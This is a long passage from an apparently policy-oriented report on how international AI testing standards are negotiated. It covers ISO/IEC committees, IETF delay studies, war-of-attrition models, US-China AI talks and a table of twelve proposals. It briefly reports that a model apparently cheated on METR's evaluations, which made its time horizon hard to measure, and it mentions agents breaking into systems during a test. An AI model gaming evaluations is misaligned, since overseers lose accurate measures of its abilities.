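Chairs, convenors and editors deal with the exact wording of a standard, though they get much less attention than the people who sign open letters. At ISO and IEC, editors prepare the text and committee chairs judge how much weight an objection carries. At the IETF, a working group chair manages the group's drafts and decides when its members have reached agreement. If experts are arguing over whether testers "should" or "shall" report cheating, chairs and editors are better placed to influence the answer than a Nobel laureate who isn't taking part.

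Convenors are supposed to use their position neutrally. A convenor who openly promotes one company's method may lose the trust of the other experts, and national bodies can still vote against the result. An effective advocate in this role would probably do less campaigning and more practical work, such as finding a definition that two opponents can accept.

The IETF study offers only limited evidence about how much influence the office of chair itself gives. Among working group drafts, those with a current or former chair as an author had a 57% chance of publication, compared with 39% for the rest. Once Simcoe and Waguespack accounted for past publications and other differences, the gap shrank to one percentage point. This suggests that chairs did well as authors mainly because of their experience. But the study did not measure how chairs affected other people's drafts, which is where they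 have formal power.

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a less direct kind of influence, which comes from professional training. Many economists at the World Bank resisted projects to reduce poverty because they couldn't put numbers on all the costs and benefits. Their training affected what they accepted as a good proposal, so they didn't need to campaign against these projects. AI testing could have a similar bias, since experts used to benchmarks may favor testing for risks they can score automatically, such as hacking, over harms that are harder to count.

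An advocate can also combine fame with a position in an organisation. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant campaigned for the protection of wounded soldiers after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention and later helped states teach its rules to their soldiers.

Bengio is the closest example in AI. He was one of more than 200 people who signed the Red Lines letter asking governments to act. He also helped decide what developers would have to promise as a chair of the EU's Code of Practice, and the final text includes outside testing. His reputation presumably helped him get that job. But unlike the Red Lines campaign, the Code had a law behind it. The AI Act already required developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, so the chairs were working out the details of an existing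 duty.

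## Who forms coalitions, and can rivals agree on tests?

Countries, companies and consortia form coalitions around AI testing standards because none of them can win a vote at ISO or IEC alone. Rivals can agree on general advice about testing, as American and Chinese experts have done for military AI. Their governments have not gone as far. By late November 2026, they had agreed in writing to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for incidents, but they had not announced a common way to test a model.

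### Why allies matter

Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, whatever its size. Suppose 35 national bodies, all of them P-members, vote on a draft International Standard. Nine votes against would defeat it, so it needs 27 in favor. A technical specification, the type of document planned for ISO/IEC 42119-8 on benchmarking and red teaming, is easier to pass because it would take 12 votes to defeat it. If only the United States and China voted against either draft, it would pass easily.

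Allies also matter well before the vote. A country with a good idea first has to find other countries that can spare experts. Later, a chair can more easily set aside an objection from one country than the same objection from six.

### One country, one voice

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Büthe and Mattli studied private international organisations that write rules for the world economy. They looked at ISO, IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for companies' financial reports. They concluded that countries do better in this rule-making when their domestic standards system fits the way the international organisation works.

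The book chapter *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology* argues that countries gain an advantage in ISO and IEC by getting involved early, before anyone has contested the text. To do this, their companies have to hear about a proposal in time and agree on what they want. That is easier in a country with a single, well-coordinated standards system, which can tell companies about proposals and relay their agreed position to the international bodies.

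Germany's standards organisations form a hierarchy, with DIN at the top. The United States has hundreds of private standards organisations, which often compete. ANSI represents the country abroad, but it can't make them all agree. An American company may therefore learn about a European proposal after the main choices have been made, and then find that other American companies want something different.

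Büthe and Mattli write in The Regulatory Review that they surveyed more than 2,000 firms in several countries and industries and held over 200 interviews. They found frequent conflicts of interest, especially between Americans and Europeans, but governments played little part.

Surveys like these rely on firms' own accounts of their influence, and a company that lost an argument may blame the system. Europe may also succeed at ISO simply because it has many national bodies with votes, while the United States has one. But the number of votes can't explain the accounting case, in which the United States had the advantage and a more unified system than Europe. This comparison makes the theory more convincing than the ISO evidence alone would.

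The part about governments is now less accurate than the rest. A Singaporean regulator developed the tools behind ISO/IEC 42119-8, and China's government has set numerical targets for its AI standards.

### How countries try to influence AI standards

China comes closest to the coordinated system that Büthe and Mattli describe. Its national committee mirrors SC 42, and more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended the committee's meetings in December 2025. Over 100 of the committee's experts are registered with the international SC 42, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) from SESEC, a European project that posts a standards expert in China.

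That is a large delegation. The organisers of SC 42's April 2026 plenary expected about 250 experts from all countries, but not all registered experts attend plenaries, so we can't calculate China's share from the two figures. Chinese experts also lead two of SC 42's five ordinary working groups, on data and on computational approaches, though neither group is responsible for the 42119 testing series. By December 2025, Chinese experts had led the writing of six published documents and were working on five more.

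Chinese government guidelines from 2024 called for publishing at least 50 national and industry standards on AI by 2026 and taking part in at least 20 international ones. By December 2025, China's plans included 344 national and industry standards. One of these, already published, sets out metrics and methods for testing large models.

China may not plan to use the international standards it helps write. Its experts lead an SC 42 project on the risks of generative AI, and some contributors from Alibaba Cloud also drafted a proposed Chinese standard on the same subject. They borrowed the structure of the international draft but expected to change the technical content substantially. At one meeting, many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first to gain an advantage at home, and an official from the institute that runs the committee said China was moving from foreign testing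 methods to its own.

The United States has a less coordinated system, but it holds SC 42's secretariat and is good at supplying drafts. The Network, whose ten members don't include China, used NIST's work as the main starting point for its guide. The Network suits the American approach because a government institute can write the text without first getting hundreds of private organisations to agree.

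The EU can influence ISO standards through its member states' votes and its market. The states vote separately, but their national bodies already meet in JTC 21, where they can compare positions. If an international text doesn't fit the AI Act, these bodies can write a European one, as they did with EN 18286. A company that wants to use one test worldwide therefore has a good reason to make the ISO version acceptable to Europeans.

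Singapore has one vote and a small market, but it has far more influence over AI testing than its size would suggest because it offers things that other countries can use. It has contributed a draft standard, testing software and much of the work in the Network's joint tests, and it hosted the April plenary. Its influence depends on larger countries continuing to like what it offers.

Each developing country has the same vote as the United States on a late draft, so the larger countries have a reason to seek its support. But a country without an expert in the working group can do little more than accept, reject or comment on what others wrote. Kenya was in a similar position in the Network's joint tests, where other members ran the models.

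### Where companies form their alliances

Companies often agree on a method among themselves before they take it to a formal committee. The best evidence that this works comes from telecoms. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) used panel data to follow companies over time in 3GPP, the organisation that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. These companies also met in private alliances and in industry consortia outside 3GPP.

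Leiponen reports in the working paper version that companies that took part in outside technical consortia contributed significantly more to new 3GPP specifications. Companies that had become central to the committees could also influence the result by proposing changes to existing specifications. Companies seem to have used the consortia to get ideas and supporters, then used the committees to turn those ideas into standards.

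An ambitious company might join more consortia and also write more proposals. If so, the consortia would deserve less of the credit. Later work on patents gives some support to the idea that consortia matter. In *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia*, Delcamp and Leiponen (2012) studied the membership of 32 wireless consortia between 2000 and 2005. Companies that met in these groups were significantly more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents essential to the 3G standard UMTS. The citations suggest that companies learned from each other, but they don't show who won the arguments over the text.

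MLCommons, a benchmark consortium helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, is the clearest equivalent in AI testing. Its members may already have agreed on what makes a good benchmark, and tried out their answer, before a committee discusses the question.

The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models, and Amazon and Meta joined later. These companies know more than almost anyone about testing unreleased models. If they agreed on how to count cheating, for example, a standards committee would have a proposal that several competitors could accept, though it might be the rule that causes those companies the least trouble.

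Competition can still prevent companies from cooperating. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 and nearly agreed in 2026 on a further plan to stress-test each other's public models, but did not reach a deal. Testing a competitor's model can reveal its weaknesses, so each company would have to trust the other not to exploit the results. A neutral tester could reduce this problem.

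### Choosing a friendlier forum

"Forum shopping" means taking a proposal to the organisation whose members or rules are most likely to produce the result you want. In one AI case, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons went from Geneva to the UN General Assembly, where no single country could block them. Advocates of AI testing could probably get a stronger text from the Network or a group of willing governments than from the G20, but that text would apply to fewer of the countries that matter.

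There can be good reasons for forum shopping. A committee of engineers is better suited to defining a confidence interval than a summit of national leaders, and a government may have to look elsewhere if one country is blocking everything. But testing could suffer if several organisations produce different methods and each company picks the one that makes its model look best, because the additional standards would not help evaluators compare results.

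### Who can afford to take part?

Joining a standards committee takes a lot of time. SC 42 held its 17th plenary eight years after its first, or about two a year. If a consumer group sent one person to both week-long meetings each year, and that person also spent one day a week on drafts and calls, the work would take nearly 60 working days a year. The group would also have to pay for flights and hotels, and some national bodies charge experts to take part.

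A large AI company can treat taking part in standards work as a normal business expense. A charity with five employees may have to stop doing something else, and a standards body in a poorer country may need the same engineer to cover food safety, electrical equipment and AI. Remote meetings save money on travel, but participants still need time to read the drafts.

Testing standards need industry's expertise. Developers know how their models behave before release, what tools they can give a tester, and which tests would take months to run. A committee without developers could easily require something impossible or miss an ability every developer already knows about.

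But the need for industry experts doesn't justify leaving others out. Outsiders can have technical expertise too. METR, for example, found and documented the cheating that made GPT-5.6 Sol so hard to measure. Affected groups also know things that developers don't, such as how people in a particular country phrase a request for medical advice. Public funding for independent experts, like the EU's existing funding for consumer and trade union groups, would help, but the experts would still need access to the models.

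### What American and Chinese experts agreed on

The United States and China are the hardest pair to bring together because they compete for the lead in AI and each worries about what the other's models could do to it. Yet experts from the two countries have agreed on how to test military AI, where we might expect cooperation to be most difficult.

They completed a white paper with Indian and European experts in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion and revision. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the American think tank CNAS, lists the 22 practices they agreed on. The talks were a "track 2" dialogue, meaning that academics and other unofficial participants spoke for themselves and could not commit their governments.

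Several of the practices would suit civilian AI as well:

- Test a system in conditions as close as possible to those in which people will use it.
- Keep testing after deployment, and check for new hazards when the system moves to a different setting.
- Test the whole system as well as its parts.
- Identify catastrophic errors in advance and plan how to prevent, detect and correct them.

The experts also recommended that states publish some of their testing processes, share lessons with each other, and consider which practices could become part of a binding agreement. They said that until states have more experience, they should follow the "precautionary principle" of being cautious with new technology whose effects are unknown or disputed.

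The agreement among experts from rival countries is encouraging, but the practices leave the most difficult decisions open. An army could promise to test a drone in realistic conditions without saying how many mistakes it would accept. It could also publish "aspects" of its process and keep every result secret. The experts could agree on how to test partly because they did not have to disclose how well any real weapon performed.

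### What the two governments put in writing

Official talks sped up in 2026. At the Beijing summit in May, delegations discussed AI "guardrails" and planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, Reuters reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

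After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two leaders wanted to work together to prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026).

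The attack on Hugging Face shows why the US and China need a channel. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might think Washington had ordered it. A quick explanation could prevent a dangerous reaction, if someone answers and the other side believes them. But the governments had not publicly settled what counts as an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff the line on each side.

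Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The American broadcaster VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism was still not operating and that the two countries had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

After the meeting, the Chinese side said that both countries had pledged to cooperate more on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The following day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA later noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

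| Subject | In writing | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments said in September that they would set one up | Not operating shortly before the Shenzhen meeting |
| AI dialogue | Both governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits | They planned the next exchange for November |
| Methods for testing models before release | No agreed method announced | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices |
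| AI safety in general | China's account of 19 November promised more cooperation | No American account immediately after the talks |
| Humans in military decisions | Not in any written statement | Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed on it |

The military agreement is hard to assess because Bessent described it in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then referred to "major" military actions and operations, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An agreement on any decision would cover a drone choosing a single target, while one on major operations might not. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points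 out.

An oral understanding can still be useful. Leaders sometimes agree on a principle first and leave the wording to officials. But an official in either country who wanted to rely on this one would have trouble proving what it covers.

### What Trump and Xi want

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (super intelligence, his administration's term for AI). Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

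Trump has argued that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. The worry is reasonable, because a rule that American companies follow and Chinese companies secretly break would leave the United States worse off. But ruling out every form of global regulation makes it harder to get commitments from China that outsiders could check. Without such commitments, the United States would have to rely on its lead, its own defences and whatever China chose to disclose.

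Xi called for the two countries to strengthen "communication and coordination" on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Earlier in the year he asked for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. He has a good argument for coordination, since an AI agent that gets out of control in one country can attack computers in the other within minutes.

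Trump's objection is broad, and Xi's proposal is vague about testing. Coordination could mean anything from an annual meeting to letting foreign experts examine Chinese models, and Xi's reported remarks don't include an offer of access. China may also have other reasons to favour cooperation. Bessent argued in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. He had an interest in saying so, but a country that is behind does usually gain more from limits on the country ahead.

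Both leaders could agree to exchange testing methods without giving up these positions, because sharing a method doesn't create a regulator. Advice on how to stop an agent from escaping a test environment would help both countries and reveal little about their best models. Test questions about building biological weapons would be harder to share, because the questions themselves could be dangerous and the scores would show how advanced each country's models were.

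Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials see a reason to talk: they argue that a dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably see the same opportunity to learn about the United States. If both sides come mainly to learn about each other, they may share as little as possible.

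The wider rivalry also makes agreement harder. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese spokesperson said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". The declaration doesn't deal with testing, but five of the nine partners also belong to the Network. China could come to see the Network's guidance as the work of a rival bloc, even where it is only sound statistical advice.

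SC 42 offers a less political route, because American and Chinese experts already work together there. Chinese experts led the writing of ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 document on measuring how well AI systems sort things into categories. At least two-thirds of the P-members that voted must have supported it. This doesn't tell us how the United States voted, and measuring whether a system can sort photographs is much less sensitive than measuring whether it can attack a power grid. Still, SC 42's members did not need a summit between the two countries to approve an international document on how to test AI.

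## Which proposals pass, and how long do they take?

Proposals on AI testing have mostly passed when they required little of developers or when a law already required the most burdensome part. How long a proposal takes depends on how much each side would lose by accepting its opponents' text, and on whether the rules let one side hold up the others. Economists have studied these disputes in technical standards, though most of their evidence comes from the internet and telecoms.

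### Waiting for the other side to give in

Economists often describe a deadlocked committee as a "war of attrition", a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) was the first paper to model standards committees this way.

Suppose two groups of companies disagree about a standard for testing AI agents. One group wants testers to count a run as a failure if the agent cheats, and the other wants them to discard the run. Each group gains V if its own rule wins and L if the other rule wins. V is larger than L, but both groups prefer either rule to no standard. Each group loses c for every year they argue, in staff time and in the missed benefits of a common test.

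A group that holds out for one more week pays a week's costs. In return, it gets a chance that the other side gives in that week, which would improve its result by V − L. If the other side were very likely to give in, it would pay to keep waiting, and if it were very unlikely to, it would be better to concede now. In the textbook equilibrium, where neither group can do better by changing its plan, the cost of waiting exactly equals the expected gain. For that to hold, each group must concede at a yearly rate of

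c / (V − L)

The dispute ends as soon as either group concedes, so the combined rate is twice as high. The average delay is therefore

(V − L) / (2c)

With V at 10, L at 6 and c at 1, each group concedes at a rate of one quarter per year, and the dispute lasts two years on average. If V rises to 14, the gap between winning and losing doubles from 4 to 8, and the average delay doubles to four years.

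Some disputes last much longer than the average. After three years, 22% of disputes would still be unresolved in the first example and 47% in the second. ISO and IEC now cancel projects that take longer than 36 months to reach the approval stage, but the threat may not be very convincing if both sides know they can start a new project afterwards.

The delay also leaves both groups worse off. In the first example, a coin toss on the first day would give each group an expected gain of 8. Two years of argument reduces that by 2, to 6, which is what a group would have got by conceding immediately. Making the argument more unpleasant doesn't help, because if c doubles, the delay halves and the expected loss stays the same.

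This model is a better fit for disputes about how to test than for disputes about whether to require a test. It assumes that both sides prefer any agreed text to none, but a company that wants no rule has no reason to concede. Waiting won't change its mind unless refusing becomes worse for it, so supporters need to outvote it, leave it out or weaken the text until it accepts.

### Can delay improve the result?

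A long argument might at least help a committee find the better text. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, added this possibility to the model. (The *RAND Journal of Economics* published the final version in 2012.)

In their model, each side knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its opponent's. Both sides get a share of the winning proposal's value, but the winner's share is larger. A side with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. As a result, the better proposal wins if the quality of the two proposals is statistically independent.

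Farrell and Simcoe measure "vested interest" as

v = (W − L) / L

where W is now the winner's share and L the loser's. The time each side is willing to wait is proportional to v. Halving v would therefore halve the delay, and the better proposal would still win. Suppose a testing company owns the only software that works with its proposed method. If it promised to license the software cheaply to everyone, its competitors would have less to lose by accepting the method.

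The model may overstate how well a war of attrition selects for quality, as Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge. The side more willing to wait wins, and a rich company can wait for reasons unrelated to the quality of its proposal. Small firms are often keener to have a standard, so they may give in to a large firm with a worse proposal. The same could happen to a small testing organisation that argues with OpenAI or Google.

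Sometimes a quick random choice is better than continuing the argument. Farrell and Simcoe give an example in which proposal quality follows a Pareto distribution, so most proposals are ordinary and a few are much better. A neutral party should let the argument continue if the average quality divided by the lowest possible quality is greater than W/L. Otherwise, it should choose at random immediately.

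For instance, let W be 10 and L be 6, so W/L is about 1.67. If the average proposal is twice as good as the worst, the committee should let the sides argue, because a random choice could easily be a bad one. If the average is only a third better than the worst, the committee should choose one at random. For many other common distributions, it should let the sides argue for a certain time and then choose at random.

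Standards bodies are unlikely to announce that they chose a proposal by coin toss. Companies might refuse to use the result, and people might submit weak proposals hoping to win by chance. Farrell and Simcoe suggest giving neutral participants a tie-breaking vote instead. A two-thirds rule can in effect give them that vote if enough voters have no stake in either proposal.

In the model, a neutral voter can end a deadlock without knowing which proposal is better, which suggests a drawback of the ISO/IEC advice that national bodies should abstain when they lack expertise. The advice makes less sense when two reasonable methods have been competing for years. It still makes sense when one text might be dangerous, since a random choice between a sound safety test and a useless one could do harm.

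### Other ways to shorten the argument

A committee can start early, before companies have products to protect, but it may not yet know what people will need. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of IPv4, the internet standard whose designers allowed too few addresses for later demand. A committee that wrote a rule for testing AI agents today might similarly fail to anticipate how agents will work in three years.

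A committee can also put both sides' preferred options into the standard. One committee ended a dispute over modems by including two competing protocols. Having two protocols can leave some modems unable to work together, but AI testers could report both results. A standard could require them to publish a model's score twice, once counting runs with cheating as failures and once excluding those runs. Each company would still advertise the score it preferred, but a careful reader could compare models on either one.

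Holding more meetings is less promising. An extra meeting may help the experts solve any remaining technical problems, but it won't give either side a reason to concede if each is waiting for the other to do so.

### What happened when business came to the internet

The best data on these delays come from the IETF, the internet standards organisation. Most of its early members were academics and government researchers, but about half of participants worked in the private sector by 1993, and over 80% did by 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) tested whether this change slowed the organisation down.

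His sample contained 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups, submitted between 1993 and 2003. For each group, he calculated what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net. Groups with higher ratios might have been slower because they had harder technical problems. He therefore compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes for information or experiment without endorsing them.

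Standards and non-binding documents go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, so a slow chair or a difficult technology should delay both. A commercial dispute should mostly delay the standards, since companies have much less reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow.

Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days (95% confidence interval about 4 to 12 days) to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation in the working groups rose by 30 points over the period, which implies almost eight months of extra delay, a large part of the 774 days that an average standard took.

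Simcoe found an effect in the same direction when he used other methods, but its size varied. Comparing documents within the same working group reduced it to 5.4 days per point. He also worried that authors sometimes turned a controversial standard into an informational document to avoid a fight. To correct for this, he used words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft to infer whether its authors had originally intended a standard. This raised the estimate to 12.3 days but made it much less certain.

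Commercial participation caused the most delay in standards close to the applications people use, where companies were developing new products. It caused less delay in standards for the internet's basic infrastructure, much of which engineers had settled before companies got involved.

Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer than the other documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to offer in a negotiation. A professor who works on a single standard can't give way in one committee in return for support in another, as a company can. This result is weaker, because the difference shrank to three months and was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents within the same group. If it is right, independent evaluators may struggle to get their methods into an AI standard even when everyone agrees that the methods are good.

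In Simcoe's own theory, unlike in a war of attrition, the sides can make concessions and the technology improves while they argue, so some delay is worthwhile. Delay becomes excessive only when the sides want different results and have difficulty compensating each other. His data show that commercial conflict slowed the IETF, but not whether faster standards would have been better for internet users.

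We also can't apply the 7.8 days directly to AI. IETF standards mostly help products work together, which gives every company a reason to want some agreement. A safety test can show that a company's product is dangerous, so the company may prefer no test.

### Does the best technology win?

Fiedler, Larrain and Prufer (2023) describe the evidence on which proposals pass as mixed. They cite a 1990 study by Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu, which found that committees favoured technologies backed by large firms that contributed a lot to the standards organisation. They also cite research by Bekkers and colleagues on "standard-essential" patents, which cover inventions that anyone following a standard has to use. It found that whether a firm declared a patent essential depended more on the firm's involvement in writing the standard than on the patent's technical merit.

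Neither finding proves that large firms forced bad technology on everyone else. Firms may contribute more when they have a strong proposal, and a large firm's support can be a good reason to choose a technology if that firm's customers will then use it. The patent study also relies on firms' own declarations, and some firms declare patents more freely than others.

The economist Spulber is more optimistic. In his model, members vote by majority and generally choose the efficient standard, even when companies in the same industry disagree. This result depends partly on the voting rules. "Efficient" here also means efficient for the members and the market they serve, so an AI testing standard could be efficient and still leave out a danger to people who never use the product.

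### Twelve proposals for AI

The next table compares proposals on AI testing and safety. Cost is "high" if a rule could delay or stop the release of a model, and "medium" if it mainly requires new procedures or staff. These ratings are rough judgements, and another reader might rate a few proposals differently.

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of November 2026 | Binding? | Cost to developers | Existing practice? | Draft ready at the start? | Decision rule | US and China |
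|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's guide to automated tests | Approved and endorsed by members | No | Low | Yes | Yes, from NIST | No published rule | US took part; China isn't a member |
| Shared tools and benchmarks (New Delhi) | Endorsed | No | Low | Yes | Not known | Each government signs or stays out | Both signed |
| Common reporting format (Paris) | Endorsed, but not yet written | No | Low | Partly | No | Each government or company signs or stays out | Neither signed |
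| ISO/IEC 42119-8 on benchmarks and red teaming | Still a draft | No | Low | Partly | Yes, from Singapore | Two-thirds of voting P-members | Positions not public |
| G7 group on testing and incidents | Blocked | No | Low | Partly | Not known | All seven governments agree | US refused; China isn't a member |
| EN 18286 on quality management | Approved, and EU law refers to it | No, but it has legal effect | Medium | Partly | No suitable one | Weighted European vote, then the Commission | Neither has a vote |
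| Risk thresholds set by each company (Seoul) | Endorsed by companies | No | Medium | Partly | Partly | Each company signs or stays out | Companies from both signed |
| Outside testing in the EU's Code of Practice | Endorsed by most leading Western developers, with exceptions | No, but it supports a binding law | High | Partly | No | Appointed chairs decide | Neither decides |
| Mandatory outside testing of frontier models | Weakened to "where appropriate" in Paris | Yes | High | Partly | No | Each government or company signs or stays out | Neither backed it |
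| Shared numerical risk thresholds | Stalled | Not settled | High | No | No | Agreement among governments | US agreed to work on them; China didn't sign |
| Binding red lines | No agreed text | Yes | High | No | No | Treaty | US rejects global governance of AI |
| International AI agency | Not created | Not settled | High | No | No | Treaty or UN resolution | US rejects global governance of AI |

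The mandatory testing proposal comes from the September 2026 call by 22 leaders. The Paris signatories accepted the proposal's principle more easily than its cost. Their text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' copy, refers to the "absolute necessity" of rigorous evaluation standards.

### Why nobody has agreed on a number

A shared numerical threshold would be a test score at which every developer had to add safeguards or withhold a model. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on defining when a frontier model's risks would be severe. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, but neither the statement from the Paris summit nor the Paris Declaration of November 2026 set any thresholds.

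One obstacle is agreeing on how to measure models. Suppose governments had required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 100 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11.3 or 270 hours, depending only on how METR counted cheating. Governments would have had to agree on a counting rule before they could tell whether the model exceeded the limit.

A government that wants to stop a release at a score of 60% has to explain why 60% is dangerous and 55% isn't. That would require a "risk model" to connect the score to real harm. UK AISI lists whether evaluations should use a risk model as an open question. A test can be useful without one, for example to compare two models on a public benchmark.

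The other obstacle is that a numerical threshold immediately divides companies into winners and losers. A developer whose model scores 65% would have to delay its release, while a competitor at 50% could carry on. In the attrition model, this is a large gap between V and L, so we would expect a long delay.

Lawmakers have agreed on a threshold for training compute, which is easier to measure than risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can estimate this number before anyone tests the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger because a smaller model can be more capable than an older, larger one.

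### The international agency

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the most powerful AI might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the next month that he was open to the idea. In 2024, his advisory body on AI proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, but did not recommend creating an agency yet. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in 2025.

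This looks like a weakened version of the proposal, but neither body can inspect a company or order a test. Even the 22 leaders who returned to the idea in September 2026 asked UN members only to consider a new institution.

The IAEA shows that rivals can create an international inspection agency. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it began work in 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. It offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology, which gave them a clear reason to join. An AI agency could similarly offer testing software and training to countries without their own institutes. That might attract many members, but it would give less to the United States and China, whose companies the agency would most need to inspect.

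### Four explanations

Cost explains most of the differences in outcome among the proposals in the table. Three of the five cheap proposals and both medium-cost ones won approval or endorsement. Only one of the five expensive proposals kept most of its strength.

That exception is outside testing in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers accepted even though a bad result could delay a release. They probably did so because the AI Act's evaluation duties applied to them whether or not they signed the code. The G7 group is an exception in the other direction, since the United States refused it even though it would have placed very little burden on developers.

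It also helps if a proposal **codifies existing practice**, meaning that it writes down what people already do. None of the three proposals without any existing practice has led to an agreed text. But all three are also expensive, so we can't tell from the table which problem stopped them. Companies tend to adopt cheap practices first, so the two explanations would be hard to separate even with more cases. The "partly" category is also easy to meet, because someone who knows that a proposal succeeded can nearly always find a company that was already doing something similar.

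A ready draft seems to matter less for whether a proposal passes than for whose ideas end up in the text. The chairs of the EU's Code started without a draft and finished in nine months. JTC 21 had an international standard on AI management available, but the Commission found it unsuitable for the AI Act. The Americans showed in the Network how a draft can shape the text.

The lack of a ready draft for the three most ambitious proposals doesn't necessarily support this explanation, because it may be a result of their poor prospects rather than the cause. People may not bother to write detailed clauses for a treaty they don't expect governments to sign.

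Powerful states have the most influence where they can block a decision. The United States stopped the G7 group because all seven governments had to agree. It had no vote on EN 18286 or the Code, and France could hold the Paris meeting without an American signature. Work on risk thresholds stalled even though the United States was among the countries that agreed in Seoul to pursue it.

The decision rule may also explain much of the difference in speed. A sign-on declaration avoids a war of attrition because objectors can leave and the others can proceed without them. The chairs of the Code acted a little like the tie-breakers in Farrell and Simcoe's model, except that they were experts with views of their own. EN 18286, which had to go through committee comments and a formal vote, took more than three years. But these texts serve different purposes, so we can't attribute the whole difference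 to their decision rules.

The proposals for red lines and an international agency failed, and any of four causes could explain why. They are expensive, go beyond current practice, had no ready draft and lack American support. Twelve cases are too few to separate these causes, especially as some of the proposals come from the same campaigns and meetings.

Britain's planned Manchester Compact should provide a better test of how much cost and powerful states matter. Its proposal for independent experts to check developers could be expensive, but some companies already allow such checks and UK AISI may supply a draft. The G20 would normally need both the United States and China to agree. If the proposal passed without being weakened, high cost would look like less of an obstacle than it does now. If the United States alone blocked it, despite a good draft and support from developers, that would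 suggest that powerful states are important.

### The proposals nobody hears about

The table leaves out proposals that failed before they became public. An expert might suggest a strict rule for testing agents and drop it after two colleagues object. A national body might decide not to submit a project because it doesn't expect enough support. Diplomats may delete a sentence from a communiqué weeks before the leaders meet.

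These missing failures could make cheap proposals look more successful than they are. For example, suppose experts suggest 20 cheap technical rules, and 12 are dropped in committee without ever becoming public. If six of the other eight pass, an outsider would see a success rate of 75%, when the real rate is 30%. If there are also five expensive proposals with famous supporters, all public from the start, and one passes, the outsider would correctly see a success rate of 20%. Cheap proposals would appear to be ahead by 55 percentage points, when the real difference is ten.

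The bias could also go the other way. If companies usually stop expensive proposals in private, the few that become public may be the ones with unusually strong support. The real success rate of expensive proposals would then be even lower than it appears.

Researchers can study which proposals pass at the IETF because it archives the drafts that fail. In Simcoe's sample, 933 of the 2,601 drafts (36%) expired without publication. AI testing standards have no comparable public archive. SC 42 and JTC 21 could create one by publishing rejected proposals and the reasons for rejecting them, even if they kept experts' names confidential.

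## Do developers follow what has been adopted?

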